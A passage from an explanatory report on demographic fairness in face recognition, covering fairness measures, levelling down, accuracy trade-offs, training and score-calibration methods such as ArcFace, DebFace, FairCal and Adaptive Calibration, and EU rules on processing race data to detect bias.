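Imbalance measures how far the average scores of similar people differ between the groups, and miscalibration measures how far the same score means different things for them. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the truth. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side of the equation the "total unfairness budget". At a given level of accuracy the budget is fixed, so a developer who reduces one kind of unfairness increases the other. The existing fairness methods they tried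 on the COMPAS data tended to trade one kind for the other, and also to enlarge the budget by making the predictions less accurate. The equation is a flawed measure of fairness because unfairness against one group can cancel out unfairness against the other and leave a small total.

Some gaps may not shrink even when the budget does. The next table keeps the watchlist example's 90% hit rate and changes only the false alert rate.

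| False alert rate, both groups | Precision, group A | Precision, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 1.8% | 6.5 points |
| 0.1% | 47.4% | 15.3% | 32.1 points |
| 0.01% | 90.0% | 64.3% | 25.7 points |
| 0.001% | 98.9% | 94.7% | 4.2 points |

At first, making the system ten times better widens the gap in precision fivefold. The unfairness budget still falls by about 28%, because the gap counts for less when there are fewer alerts. In the last row the conflict has nearly disappeared, but the system there makes only one false alert for every 100,000 innocent people, a rate that becomes harder to achieve as the watchlist grows.

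### Levelling down

If a fairness rule only requires two groups' numbers to be equal, a developer can satisfy it by making results worse for the better-served group. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of software that predicts lung cancer but misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developer can lower the threshold for Black patients, which catches more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. Eventually there are too many false alarms to lower it further. If a gap remains, the developer can still close it by missing more cancers among white patients, though this doesn't help Black patients.

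Fairness methods often make results worse for the better-served group without anybody intending it. They usually look for the most accurate system that meets the equality rule, and reversing the system's least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least. Both groups have such borderline cases, so the most accurate solution is to raise the worse-served group's rate part of the way and lower the better-served group's rate until they meet.

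Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, with a slightly more flexible model. They enforced three equality rules separately, and each one made results worse for the group that had been doing better. They also cite a review of computer vision by Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods reduced the average true positive rate for every group.

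Some measures designed for face recognition reward levelling down too. Kotwal and Marcel (2023), in *Fairness Index Measures to Evaluate Bias in Biometric Recognition*, propose comparing how well a system separates same-person pairs from different-person pairs in each group. For group i, the separation z_i is the difference between the average scores of the two kinds of pair. With K groups, the index is

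1 − (2/K) × (|z₁ − z_mean| + … + |z_K − z_mean|)

This can reveal differences that error rates at one threshold miss. But if the separation is 0.6 for one group and 0.4 for another, the index is 0.8. A developer could then raise the index to a perfect 1 by degrading the first group's separation to 0.4.

Levelling down is occasionally defensible as a form of pressure. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing all marriage licences until the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. A company could likewise withhold a face recognition product from all its customers until it worked well enough for every group. That would be a temporary measure to bring about an improvement, whereas the levelled-down system that a fairness method produces is the finished one.

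As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest setting a minimum standard that every group has to reach:

TPR_g ≥ r, for every group g

If fairness means meeting a minimum standard for each group, making the system worse for anybody brings it no closer to the target. A test of this idea on a standard dataset set a minimum for the share of people a program selected. The program raised women's selection rate to match men's and left men's rate unchanged. It lost more overall accuracy than ordinary equalisation would have, and people have to decide whether the improvement is worth the lost accuracy.

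A police force using face recognition would also need a maximum false alert rate for every group, alongside the minimum hit rate. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend deliberately producing more false positives for disadvantaged groups and paying for the follow-up. That makes sense for cancer screening, where a false positive leads to an extra scan, but in a police search the false positive is itself the harm.

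Suppose a system wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people in group A and 0.4% in group B. Raising group A's rate to 0.4% would make the rates equal, but it would add 300 false alerts for every 100,000 innocent people in that group. Capping both groups' rates at 0.2% would leave group B's rate at twice group A's, but it would spare 200 of every 100,000 innocent people in group B a false alert without harming anyone in group A.

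Brown and Russell take a similar view and publish the figure for the worst-served group instead of the gap between groups, so that a buyer can ask whether the system is good enough for everyone. They also list each group's results, because an improvement for the worst-served group can coincide with harm to another.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Many researchers assume that making a system fairer must make it less accurate. This is true of a system that is already as accurate as its data and design allow. If such a system makes more mistakes about one group, it can equalize its error rates only by making more mistakes about the other. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found this trade-off in criminal justice, child welfare, hiring and advertising. Smola and Smola prove a version of it for systems that try to remove group information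 from the data before making predictions. The more the groups' base rates differ, the more fairness such a system has to give up to keep the same predictive power.

However, systems in use are rarely as accurate as they could be. Smith and colleagues tested the assumption on American property taxes, using 26 million house sales from 2018 to 2023 in 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties. Local officials estimate what each house is worth, and owners pay tax in proportion to that estimate. Officials who know little about a house tend to guess close to the local average, so owners of cheap houses pay too much and owners of expensive ones pay too little.

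Counties that valued property more accurately also valued it more fairly. When Smith and colleagues built their own valuation models and gave them more information about each property, accuracy improved in most cases, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. Adding free census data about the neighbourhood would improve both in hundreds of counties. Assessors' offices had plenty of room to improve, since only 16% of those in a 2019 survey used statistical models of this kind.

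House valuation is a favourable case, because the same lack of information causes both the inaccuracy and the unfairness. Elzayn and Goldin's equation supports the more general claim that accuracy and fairness can improve together, since more accurate yes-or-no predictions have less total unfairness. But the equation applies to the total, so a developer may still have to give up some accuracy to improve one particular measure of fairness. Elzayn and Goldin find a looser link between accuracy and total unfairness for predictions of a quantity, such as a price.

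Face recognition shows both patterns. In NIST's figures from June 2024, Toshiba's algorithm missed no more genuine matches than SenseTime's, but its false match rate for the worst-served group was about a quarter as high. A buyer could therefore have got a fairer system by choosing Toshiba's. Of nine leading algorithms in the same data, five had a rival that did at least as well on both measures and better on at least one.

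The other four algorithms, from Recognito, CloudWalk, Toshiba and Paravision, do show a trade-off, with the FMR for the worst-served group falling as missed genuine matches rise. Paravision's algorithm has less than a twentieth of Recognito's FMR for that group, but misses six more matches in every 10,000 genuine comparisons. The four algorithms come from different companies with different data and methods, so these figures don't rule out a system that does better than all of them on both measures.

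## Can a face recognition model be trained to treat groups alike?

Changes to training can narrow the gaps between groups, but the main methods have not closed them, and the usual tests overstate the gains. Training on the same number of faces from each group doesn't produce equal error rates, so researchers have also tried changing the training objective, the information in the embedding and the network's design.

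### What training rewards

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, built the safety margin between people into the loss. For a single photograph, the loss is

loss = −log(A / (A + B))

A = e^(s × cos(θ_own + m))

B = e^(s × cos θ₁) + e^(s × cos θ₂) + …, with one term for every other person

Here θ_own is the angle between the photograph's embedding and the right person's reference direction, and θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the angles to everyone else's. The scale s, usually 64, controls how sharply the loss reacts to small differences. The margin m, usually 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), is added to the right person's angle to make the correct match harder to score well.

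Suppose a photograph lies 30 degrees from the right person and 60 degrees from the only other person. Without the margin, the loss would be practically zero and training would barely move the photograph. The margin increases the first angle from 30 to 59 degrees in the loss calculation. This raises the loss to about 0.24, so training keeps moving the photograph towards the right person. This is why margin losses produce well-separated faces.

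Training adjusts the network's settings to reduce the average loss over all the photographs, so each group counts in proportion to its share of them. Wang and Deng (2019) report in *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* that people from East Asia and India made up only 8% of the commonly used training collections. A change that lowered the loss by 0.01 for the other 92% and raised it by 0.1 for these 8% would still reduce the average by about 0.001. Training would therefore favour the change, even though it harms the small group ten times as much as it helps the large one.

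Wang and Deng used the RFW benchmark to test a network trained with ArcFace on photographs from the web. The network grouped each person's photographs about equally tightly in all four racial groups, at about 35 or 36 degrees from their centre. But it separated different people less clearly if they weren't white. The nearest other person in the same group was on average 66 degrees away for white people, 60 for Indian people, 59 for African people and 56 for Asian people.

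### A different margin for each group

The margin pushes people apart, so one remedy is to give crowded groups a different margin. Wang and Deng keep the margin fixed for white people and let it vary for the other three groups during training. A small second network chooses the margins by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. At each step it receives the group, the group's current margin and the difference between the group's spacing and white people's. It then raises, lowers or keeps the margin, and earns a reward if the difference shrinks. A difference in either direction counts, so the rewards don't favor separating any group better than white people.

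In *Jointly De-biasing Face Recognition and Demographic Attribute Estimation*, Gong, Liu and Jain (2019) trained their system on BUPT-Balancedface, which has 7,000 people from each group. On RFW, the system correctly judged 96.3% of pairs of white faces and between 94.7% and 95.0% of pairs in the other groups. The gap between white and African faces was 1.6 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for the ordinary ArcFace network that Sarridis and colleagues trained on a similar collection. The two networks may differ in other ways too.

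Neto and colleagues describe a related method that learns a separate set of masks for each group. Each set strengthens or weakens the network's pattern detectors so that the embedding emphasises features typical of its group. The network needs a group label for every face it processes, including faces that fit none of its categories well.

### Removing sex and race from the embedding

Another approach is to strip information about groups out of the embedding, on the theory that a network can't treat women differently if its numbers don't show who is a woman. Gong and colleagues built a network called DebFace that turns each photograph into four lists of 512 numbers, for identity, sex, race and age. A classifier learns to read each list. The main network, meanwhile, learns to make the identity list useless to the other classifiers, which is why researchers call the method adversarial. If a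 classifier chooses between K categories and gives them probabilities p₁ to p_K, the main network tries to minimise

adversarial loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_K) / K

For two sexes, the loss is 1.20 when the classifier gives one sex a 90% probability and falls to its minimum of 0.69 when it gives each sex 50%. The main network therefore minimizes this loss by making the classifier able only to guess.

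Gong and colleagues trained DebFace on a large set of celebrity photographs, with sex, race and age labels estimated by software. They compared it with an ordinary network of the same design on groups defined by all three attributes. For each group, they measured the chance that two photographs of the same person get a higher similarity score than photographs of two different people. The standard deviation across the groups was 5.1 points for DebFace and 6.8 for the ordinary network. Across races alone, it was 3.7 for DebFace and 5.5 for the ordinary network. Part of this narrowing came from DebFace doing worse than the ordinary network on groups with many training photographs.

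The effect on overall accuracy was mixed. On IJB-C, a benchmark of difficult web photographs and video frames, DebFace found 89.5% of genuine matches at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network. At the stricter rate of 1 in 100,000, DebFace found slightly more, 82.0% against 80.2%.

Gong and colleagues also conclude that DebFace treats races more equally than Wang and Deng's adaptive margins, because its accuracy on RFW has a standard deviation of 0.83 points across races, against 0.93. The 0.93 seems to be an arithmetic mistake. The formula that gives 0.83 for DebFace gives 0.63 for the four accuracies they list for the adaptive margins. The adaptive margins therefore treated races more equally, and they were also more accurate.

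Removing group information can damage recognition because sex and race help to tell people apart. If the embeddings of men and women had exactly the same distribution, two random women would be no more likely to match than two random men, which would equalise false matches. But a woman would then match a random man as easily as another woman. (Missed matches could still differ, because they depend on how much one person's photographs vary.)

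Suppose a database holds 100,000 people, 10,000 of them from the same group as the person in the probe image. If the false match rate is 1 in a million within the group and 1 in 10 million across groups, about 1.9% of searches for people who aren't in the database return a false match. If completely removing group information raised the cross-group rate to the within-group rate, the figure would be 9.5%.

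DebFace removed only part of the demographic information from its identity embedding. A new classifier could still tell sex from the embedding 73% of the time, down from 95% for the ordinary network, and race 62% of the time, down from 90%. Even so, DebFace's false matches were more often between people of different races or ages than the ordinary network's were. When Gong and colleagues added sex and race back into the embedding, its accuracy matched or exceeded the ordinary network's on every benchmark. They suggest this version for uses where bias matters less.

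In *PASS*, Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2021) remove the information with less computation. They leave a finished network unchanged and train a small add-on that converts the network's 512 output numbers into 256. They train several classifiers to predict sex or race from the result, and train the add-on to defeat whichever classifier is hardest to fool. They retrain only one classifier at a time because, if all of them were retrained together, the add-on could keep switching between two ways of encoding the information.

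The table shows their results on IJB-C with a strong ArcFace network. The gap is the percentage-point difference between the shares of genuine matches that the system found for men and for women.

| FMR | Gap, original | Gap, sex removed | Gap, sex and race removed | Matches found, original | Matches found, sex removed | Matches found, sex and race removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 92.9% | 91.9% | 88.1% |
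| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 95.3% | 94.6% | 93.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 97.4% | 96.2% | 95.0% |

Removing the information always reduced accuracy, but it narrowed the gap only at some settings and widened it at others. The skin-tone gap shrank more reliably, from 1.3 percentage points to about 0.6 at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. But the system also got worse at recognizing dark-skinned people, the group the method was meant to help, and found 91.9% of their genuine matches, down from 93.8%.

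### How separate thresholds hide the gap

All these tests set the threshold separately for each group, while a deployed system usually has one threshold for everybody. A team at the University of Zurich warns about this flaw in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*. Most studies that report accuracy on RFW choose the best threshold for each group, and Dhar and colleagues fix the false match rate within each group.

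Suppose that in group A, pairs of photos of different people score 0 on average and pairs of the same person score 0.6, while in group B both averages are 0.1 higher. Each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, the system is right 99.87% of the time in both groups and appears perfectly fair. With a single threshold of 0.35, the false match rate is 0.023% in group A and 0.62% in group B, about 27 times higher, while the rate of missed matches is about 27 times higher in group A. DebFace's measure would also fail to detect this difference, because it compares pairs only within a group and wouldn't change if every score in that group rose by the same amount.

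The two ways of testing can give opposite results about which system is fairer. When the Zurich researchers doubled the depth of an ordinary ArcFace network from 50 layers to 100, average accuracy on RFW rose from 95.4% to 96.0%, and the standard deviation between races fell from 0.93 to 0.67 points, making the deeper network fairer by the usual measure. But at a single threshold, its false matches and missed matches were both less evenly spread, on RFW and on the two other collections they used.

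### Pushing apart the most similar strangers

The Zurich team's own method addresses another mismatch between training and use. ArcFace compares photographs with reference directions, but a finished system compares photographs with one another, and its false matches come from the few pairs of strangers who look most alike. The researchers therefore add a contrastive loss, which compares the photographs directly:

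contrastive loss = −average of log(e^(s × cos(a, p)) / S)

In this formula, a is the embedding of one photograph, p is the embedding of another photograph of the same person, and the average covers all such photographs in the current batch. S is the sum of e^(s × cos(a, x)), where x ranges over the embeddings of those photographs and of a selection of strangers. With s at 64, a stranger whose similarity is 0.4 counts about 600 times as much as one at 0.3, so training concentrates on the closest lookalikes. DeSCon-Hard, the version that did best overall, uses the ten most similar strangers from the same racial group. The method needs group labels only during training.

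The researchers trained their networks on BUPT-Balancedface and retrained several rival methods the same way. These included RamFace, a later version of adaptive margins, and MixFairFace, which mixes the features of different people during training and needs no group labels. The table shows results on celebrity photographs from the VGGFace2 collection, with one threshold for all groups. The unevenness scores run from 0, when every group has the same error rate, to 1, when a single group has all the errors.

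| Method | Layers | Genuine matches found | Unevenness of false matches | Unevenness of missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 50 | 87.0% | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| RamFace | 50 | 87.5% | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| MixFairFace | 50 | 87.3% | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| DeSCon-Hard | 50 | 87.2% | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| ArcFace | 100 | 87.9% | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| RamFace | 100 | 88.2% | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| MixFairFace | 100 | 87.8% | 0.89 | 0.13 |
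| DeSCon-Hard | 100 | 88.0% | 0.80 | 0.14 |

With both networks, DeSCon-Hard spread both kinds of error a little more evenly across groups and found slightly more genuine matches. Adaptive margins spread false matches less evenly in the smaller network but more evenly in the larger one. False matches remained very uneven across groups with all the methods.

The paper reports larger gains on two other benchmarks, but they are based on very few errors. On RFW, every score for false matches is close to an odd multiple of 1/33, the pattern that 11 false matches split among four equal groups would produce. On BFW, a benchmark balanced by race and sex, the scores fit about 27 false matches among eight groups. With the smaller network, DeSCon-Hard's improvement over ArcFace on each benchmark is no larger than the change from moving one false match to another group. On missed matches, which were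 far more numerous, the method made a small but consistent improvement on both benchmarks.

### Searching for a fairer architecture

All of these methods start from a standard network. Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, asked whether the network's design was itself a source of bias. They trained 29 existing architectures with various losses and settings, 355 runs in all, on sets of celebrity photographs balanced between men and women. They defined a test photograph's rank as the number of pictures of other people that were closer to it than the nearest picture of the same person, and the gap as the difference between men's and women's average ranks.

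Among the reasonably accurate networks, a network's error rate was only weakly correlated with its gap between groups (0.11 on one collection and 0.29 on the other). A developer who picks the most accurate design and then tries to fix its bias may therefore have passed over a design with a smaller gap.

The researchers then used a program to search for better designs. It started from the most accurate architecture and varied three operations in its repeating building block. Each operation had nine options, giving 729 possible designs. The program also varied the loss and the training settings, and looked for combinations with few errors and a small gap between groups. The project took about 88,000 hours of computing on graphics cards, or ten years on a single card.

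On VGGFace2, the design the search found had a gap of 0.23 and an error rate of 3.7%, compared with 0.27 and 3.6% for the starting architecture (4.0% in another of the paper's tables). That is a modest gain for so much computing. It held up on new data in one respect, since the new designs also did well on differences between races and ages, which the search had ignored. They also carried less information about sex, which a classifier could predict from the final layer 70% of the time, compared with 86% to 91% for versions of the starting architecture.

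The paper's most striking result is a gap of 0.03 on CelebA, the other collection, which it describes as a 98.9% improvement. The researchers got this result by deliberately mislabelling some training photographs of the better-served sex for one of their new designs, which raised its error rate from 3.3% to 5.2%. The same mislabelling more than doubled the gap in two related designs and raised their error rates above 12%, so the 0.03 gap was probably luck.

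Dooley and colleagues also applied older remedies to eight networks, four on each collection. Group-specific margins narrowed the gap in two networks and widened it in six. SensitiveNets, which removes group information from finished embeddings much as PASS does, narrowed it in four, widened it in three and left one unchanged. These tests don't use a threshold, so they don't measure how often a system would match a stranger, but they suggest that a remedy that works on its inventors' network may fail on another.

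### New data and newer models

Testing a method only on a fairness benchmark can also miss a large loss of accuracy. MixFairFace spread missed matches more evenly across groups than any other method in the Zurich team's main comparison on RFW. But on IJB-C, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the 50-layer version found only 73% of genuine matches, compared with 91% for ordinary ArcFace.

Many of the experiments used models well behind the current state of the art. On AgeDB, a benchmark of faces at different ages, the best design from Dooley and colleagues' search on VGGFace2 scored 80%, while the Zurich team's ordinary ArcFace network scored 97%. DeSCon did even out missed matches across groups without reducing accuracy when used with AdaFace, a stronger loss than ArcFace. But the Zurich researchers trained their models on only 1.3 million photographs, because larger collections such as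 WebFace260M lack reliable group labels. Software could supply the labels, but its mistakes would affect which strangers the method pushes apart.

Better models alone have not solved the problem. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* tested six openly available recognition models, trained in the ordinary way, on real faces. The average results were as follows, with one threshold per model and an overall FMR of 1 in 1,000:

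| Group | FMR on BFW, relative to the average | FMR on RFW, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 1.70 | 1.14 |
| Asian | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| Black or African | 0.72 | 1.63 |
| White | 0.17 | 0.13 |

White faces had by far the fewest false matches on both benchmarks, BFW and RFW. Black faces had fewer false matches than average on BFW but the most of any group on RFW, so a developer who used BFW to decide which groups needed a larger margin might overlook them. In the same study's tests on synthetic faces, newer models were more accurate but no fairer.

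## Can unequal match scores be corrected after training?

Buyers of face recognition systems usually can't retrain the model, but they can change how the system turns scores into decisions. These changes can bring false match rates for different groups much closer together, though they often make the system miss more genuine matches in the group they are meant to help. The simplest versions also require knowing each person's race or sex.

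### A separate threshold for each group

In an invented example, similarity scores for photographs of two different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups, averaging 0.10 in group A and 0.16 in group B. Scores for two photographs of the same person average 0.80 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

| Threshold | False match rate, A | False match rate, B | Missed matches, A | Missed matches, B |
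|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 for both | 1 in 9,300 | 1 in 1,030 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.53 for both | 1 in 117,000 | 1 in 9,300 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.47 for A, 0.53 for B | 1 in 9,300 | 1 in 9,300 | 0.3% | 1.2% |

With a single threshold of 0.47, group B has about nine times as many false matches as group A. Raising the threshold for both groups, as British police tried, reduces false matches in each, but B's rate is then nearly 13 times A's. Raising it only for B makes the two rates equal, but the system then misses four times as many of B's genuine matches as before.

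The higher threshold would have no drawback if B's same-person scores were also 0.06 higher. In the example they aren't, so the model is worse at telling B's faces apart, and a new threshold can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

Setting a threshold for each group also takes a lot of data. A tester with 100,000 pairs of strangers from a group has only about ten false matches from which to estimate the score that 1 in 10,000 pairs exceeds. For a small group, which supplies fewer pairs, the threshold will be very imprecise.

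The software also needs the person's demographic group to select a threshold. *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (Linghu, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues, 2024) assumes that somebody recorded the group when enrolling the reference image, so the probe image needs no label.

### Putting scores on a common scale

Score normalisation changes the scores instead of the threshold. The version closest to group thresholds measures the average μ and the standard deviation σ of strangers' scores within each group, then converts every raw score s:

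s′ = (s − μ) / σ

In the example, a raw score of 0.50 becomes 4.0 in group A and 3.4 in group B. A common threshold of 3.7 equals a raw threshold of 0.47 for A and 0.53 for B. The operator can later make the system stricter by raising the common threshold, as long as the bell curve still fits the rare high scores that cause false matches.

Older forms of normalisation adjust scores for each individual. The software compares one of the two photographs with a cohort of other people's photographs and calculates μ and σ from the resulting scores. Someone whose photograph resembles many others in the cohort then needs a higher raw score to match. This requires no record of race, but Linghu and colleagues found that it didn't improve fairness at the strict thresholds needed for security. They got better results by calculating μ and σ in advance for each group, using pairs of photographs of different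 people in the cohort.

Lining up the strangers' scores can push the same-person scores apart. In the example, the same-person average was 0.80 in both groups, but after normalisation it is 7.0 in A and 6.4 in B. Linghu and colleagues therefore also tested two methods that take both kinds of pair into account. One is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve for each group:

s′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−αs − β))

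A fitting procedure chooses α and β so that same-person pairs in the group come out near 1 and strangers near 0. The other method, which is their own, combines two bell curves:

s′ = F_same(s) − (1 − F_different(s))

Here F_same(s) is the share of the group's same-person scores at or below s, and F_different(s) is the share of its different-person scores at or below s. With a threshold of s, the first term is the group's rate of missed matches and the bracket is its false match rate. A common threshold on the new scale therefore gives every group the same difference between the two error rates, but each rate can still differ between groups.

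In the example, this method would hardly help. If A's threshold stayed at the equivalent of 0.47, B's would rise only to about 0.478, and B would still have about seven times as many false matches as A. Missed matches are nearly 30 times as common as false matches in group A, so they account for most of the difference.

Linghu and colleagues tested their methods on five recognition networks and two collections of photographs. They report that most of the methods made results fairer without reducing the networks' accuracy. However, their fairness measure gives equal weight to false and missed matches, and they say the largest gains depend on that weighting. A border agency that worries mainly about impostors would need to check the false match rates separately.

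### Clusters instead of races

Another way to avoid recording race is to let an algorithm sort the faces. Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2020), in *Post-comparison mitigation of demographic bias in face recognition using fair score normalization*, divide the embedding space into 100 clusters of similar faces. For each cluster, they find the threshold that gives a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. They then correct each score by the average amount by which the two photographs' cluster thresholds, t₁ and t₂, differ from the overall threshold t:

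s′ = s − ((t₁ − t) + (t₂ − t)) / 2

If the overall threshold is 0.6 and both photographs belong to a cluster whose own threshold is 0.3, the correction raises a raw score of 0.4 to 0.7, and the system accepts a match it would otherwise reject. In one collection of photographs, the best thresholds for different clusters ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so a single threshold would have worked poorly for many faces. In the most successful test, the method reduced the bias between men and women by 82.7%.

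Salvador, Cairns and colleagues (2021), in *FairCal*, use the same kind of clusters but turn each score into a probability:

1. An algorithm sorts the photographs into 100 clusters by their embeddings.
2. For each cluster, the method collects pairs with at least one photograph in the cluster and a known answer. It fits a curve that converts a score into the probability that the two photographs show the same person.
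3. For a new pair, it reads a probability from each photograph's cluster and averages the two. The cluster with more pairs behind its curve counts for more.

A single probability threshold then applies to everyone. The operator can change it without repeating the procedure, whereas the cluster thresholds of Terhörst and colleagues work for only one false match rate.

In one test with an overall false match rate of 5%, Black people had 15 times as many false matches as white people before the correction and 1.2 times as many after it. No bank or border agency would accept a false match rate of 5%, so the next table shows stricter settings. Its figures are the standard deviation of the groups' false match rates in percentage points, so lower figures mean more equal rates. FaceNet is an older model, trained here on a fairly small collection. "Group calibration" means FairCal's procedure with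 true group labels instead of clusters.

| Model and benchmark | Overall FMR | No correction | FairCal | Group thresholds | Group calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, BFW | 1% | 3.22 | 0.95 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| FaceNet, BFW | 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| ArcFace, BFW | 1% | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 1.07 |
| ArcFace, BFW | 0.1% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

FairCal helped FaceNet, the weak model, a great deal. At the 0.1% setting, it also raised the share of genuine matches FaceNet found from 33.6% to 46.7%. Salvador and colleagues explain that an embedding contains information missing from the similarity score, and that this information can show where the model is likely to be wrong. ArcFace already found 86.3% of genuine matches, and FairCal changed neither its accuracy nor its gap at that setting. The method seems to correct the faults of poor models better than the differences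 that remain in good ones.

### Adaptive Calibration

Clusters have hard edges, so two very similar faces can fall on either side of a boundary and get different corrections. Brown and Russell remove the boundaries in a method they call Adaptive Calibration. It takes the midpoint m of the two embeddings e₁ and e₂, which shows roughly where in the embedding space the pair lies, and uses it along with the similarity score s:

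m = (e₁ + e₂) / 2

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · m + a × s + b)))

p is the estimated probability of a match. A standard fitting procedure sets the numbers w, a and b using pairs known to match or not match. It doesn't require group labels or change the recognition model.

Rearranging the formula shows the connection with group thresholds. To reach a chosen probability p*, and provided that a is positive, a pair needs a raw score of at least

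s = (log(p* / (1 − p*)) − b − w · m) / a

The required score changes gradually with m, so each part of the embedding space in effect has its own threshold.

A more elaborate version, AC-Density, first estimates the probability from the score alone, then adds a correction for the pair's location. The correction takes into account how far the pair's midpoint is from its 20 nearest neighbours in the calibration data. A large distance means the pair is in a sparse region, where underrepresented groups are more likely to be.

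The results are mixed. The table gives the share of genuine matches found on RFW at an overall false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Method | ArcFace | AdaFace | MagFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.7% | 70.8% | 49.6% |
| FairCal | 65.9% | 71.8% | 52.2% |
| Adaptive Calibration, basic | 63.7% | 70.7% | 50.4% |
| Adaptive Calibration, AC-Density | 64.9% | 72.4% | 46.6% |

AC-Density raised ArcFace's share by about three points and lowered MagFace's by three, while FairCal did better with both. None of these differences is reliable. Brown and Russell tested on each of ten parts of the benchmark in turn, and AC-Density's result with ArcFace had a standard deviation of nearly 13 points across them. At such a strict setting, each part contains only about one false match, so a single pair of lookalikes can shift the threshold a lot.

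A steadier measure is how often a same-person pair scores higher than a pair of strangers. In the worst-served group, AC-Density raised this from 96.3% to 97.4% with ArcFace and from 94.1% to 95.9% with MagFace. Group thresholds can't improve this figure, because they leave the order of scores within a group unchanged. But a better order overall doesn't guarantee a better result at a strict threshold. With MagFace, the share of genuine matches found at such a threshold in the worst-served group fell from 44.5% to 39.0%.

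A method that doesn't use labels still needs enough faces from every group. When Brown and Russell kept only 5% of the African pairs in the calibration data, the basic version's probabilities for African faces became less accurate than those from a method that ignored location. A developer who doesn't know who is in the calibration data can't tell whether this has happened.

### What true group labels add

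Brown and Russell also tested three methods that use each person's true group. The next table shows the results with ArcFace at an overall false match rate of 1%. The gaps are differences between groups, in percentage points.

| Method | Uses labels | RFW: gap in genuine matches found | RFW: gap in FMR | BFW: gap in genuine matches found | BFW: gap in FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | 8.0 | 1.8 | 12.1 | 1.9 |
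| FairCal | No | 9.3 | 1.6 | 12.2 | 1.6 |
| Adaptive Calibration, basic | No | 6.7 | 1.6 | 11.3 | 1.7 |
| AC-Density | No | 7.8 | 1.6 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| Group calibration | Yes | 13.0 | 1.5 | 11.8 | 1.8 |
| Group thresholds | Yes | 16.1 | 1.3 | 12.8 | 1.2 |
| Group normalisation | Yes | 17.8 | 1.3 | 13.0 | 1.1 |

On RFW, using group labels seems to do more harm than good. Group thresholds and group normalisation narrowed the gap in false matches by half a point, which is within the normal variation between test parts, but doubled the gap in genuine matches found. This is the same trade-off as in the invented example. On BFW, the same two methods cut the gap in false matches by about 40% and widened the gap in genuine matches found by less than a point.

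BFW is probably the better test because it has hundreds of thousands of pairs, compared with RFW's 24,000, and because RFW's pairs of strangers were chosen to look alike. When Linghu and colleagues replaced those pairs with random strangers of the same race and sex, the same network found 89.7% of genuine matches instead of 63.0% at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. A correction fitted to lookalikes may therefore be wrong for ordinary travellers. Brown and Russell also set the group thresholds for a false match rate of 5% but tested them at 1%, so thresholds set for 1% might have done better.

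Group calibration can introduce errors because it assigns zero probability of a match to any two photographs with different group labels. This is always correct in a laboratory, but in a real database it would permanently lock out anyone whose records disagree about the label, such as the people in NIST's database with conflicting entries for sex.

### Recording race in order to measure bias

Testing whether a correction works for each group requires group labels, even if the correction itself doesn't. Salvador and colleagues, and Brown and Russell, developed methods that ignore race, but they needed benchmarks with race labels to show how those methods affected each race. A company that refuses on principle to record race can't find out whether its product works equally well for people of every race.

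The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of "special categories" of personal data, including racial or ethnic origin and biometric data used to identify a person, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so a developer can check for gaps between men and women more easily than for gaps between races. The rules still apply to a face recognition company that leaves out race labels, because the embeddings are themselves biometric data.

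Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 let providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of data, including data on race, when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems.

The extension matters for face recognition because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that search for people at a distance but leaves out those that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. A company that sold only face verification could not rely on Article 10(5), and neither could a police force that wanted to test a system it had bought. The regulation's preamble gives the similar reason that bias can also result from what a system's users do.

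Anyone who relies on Article 4a has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
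- Its records explain why the sensitive data was strictly necessary.

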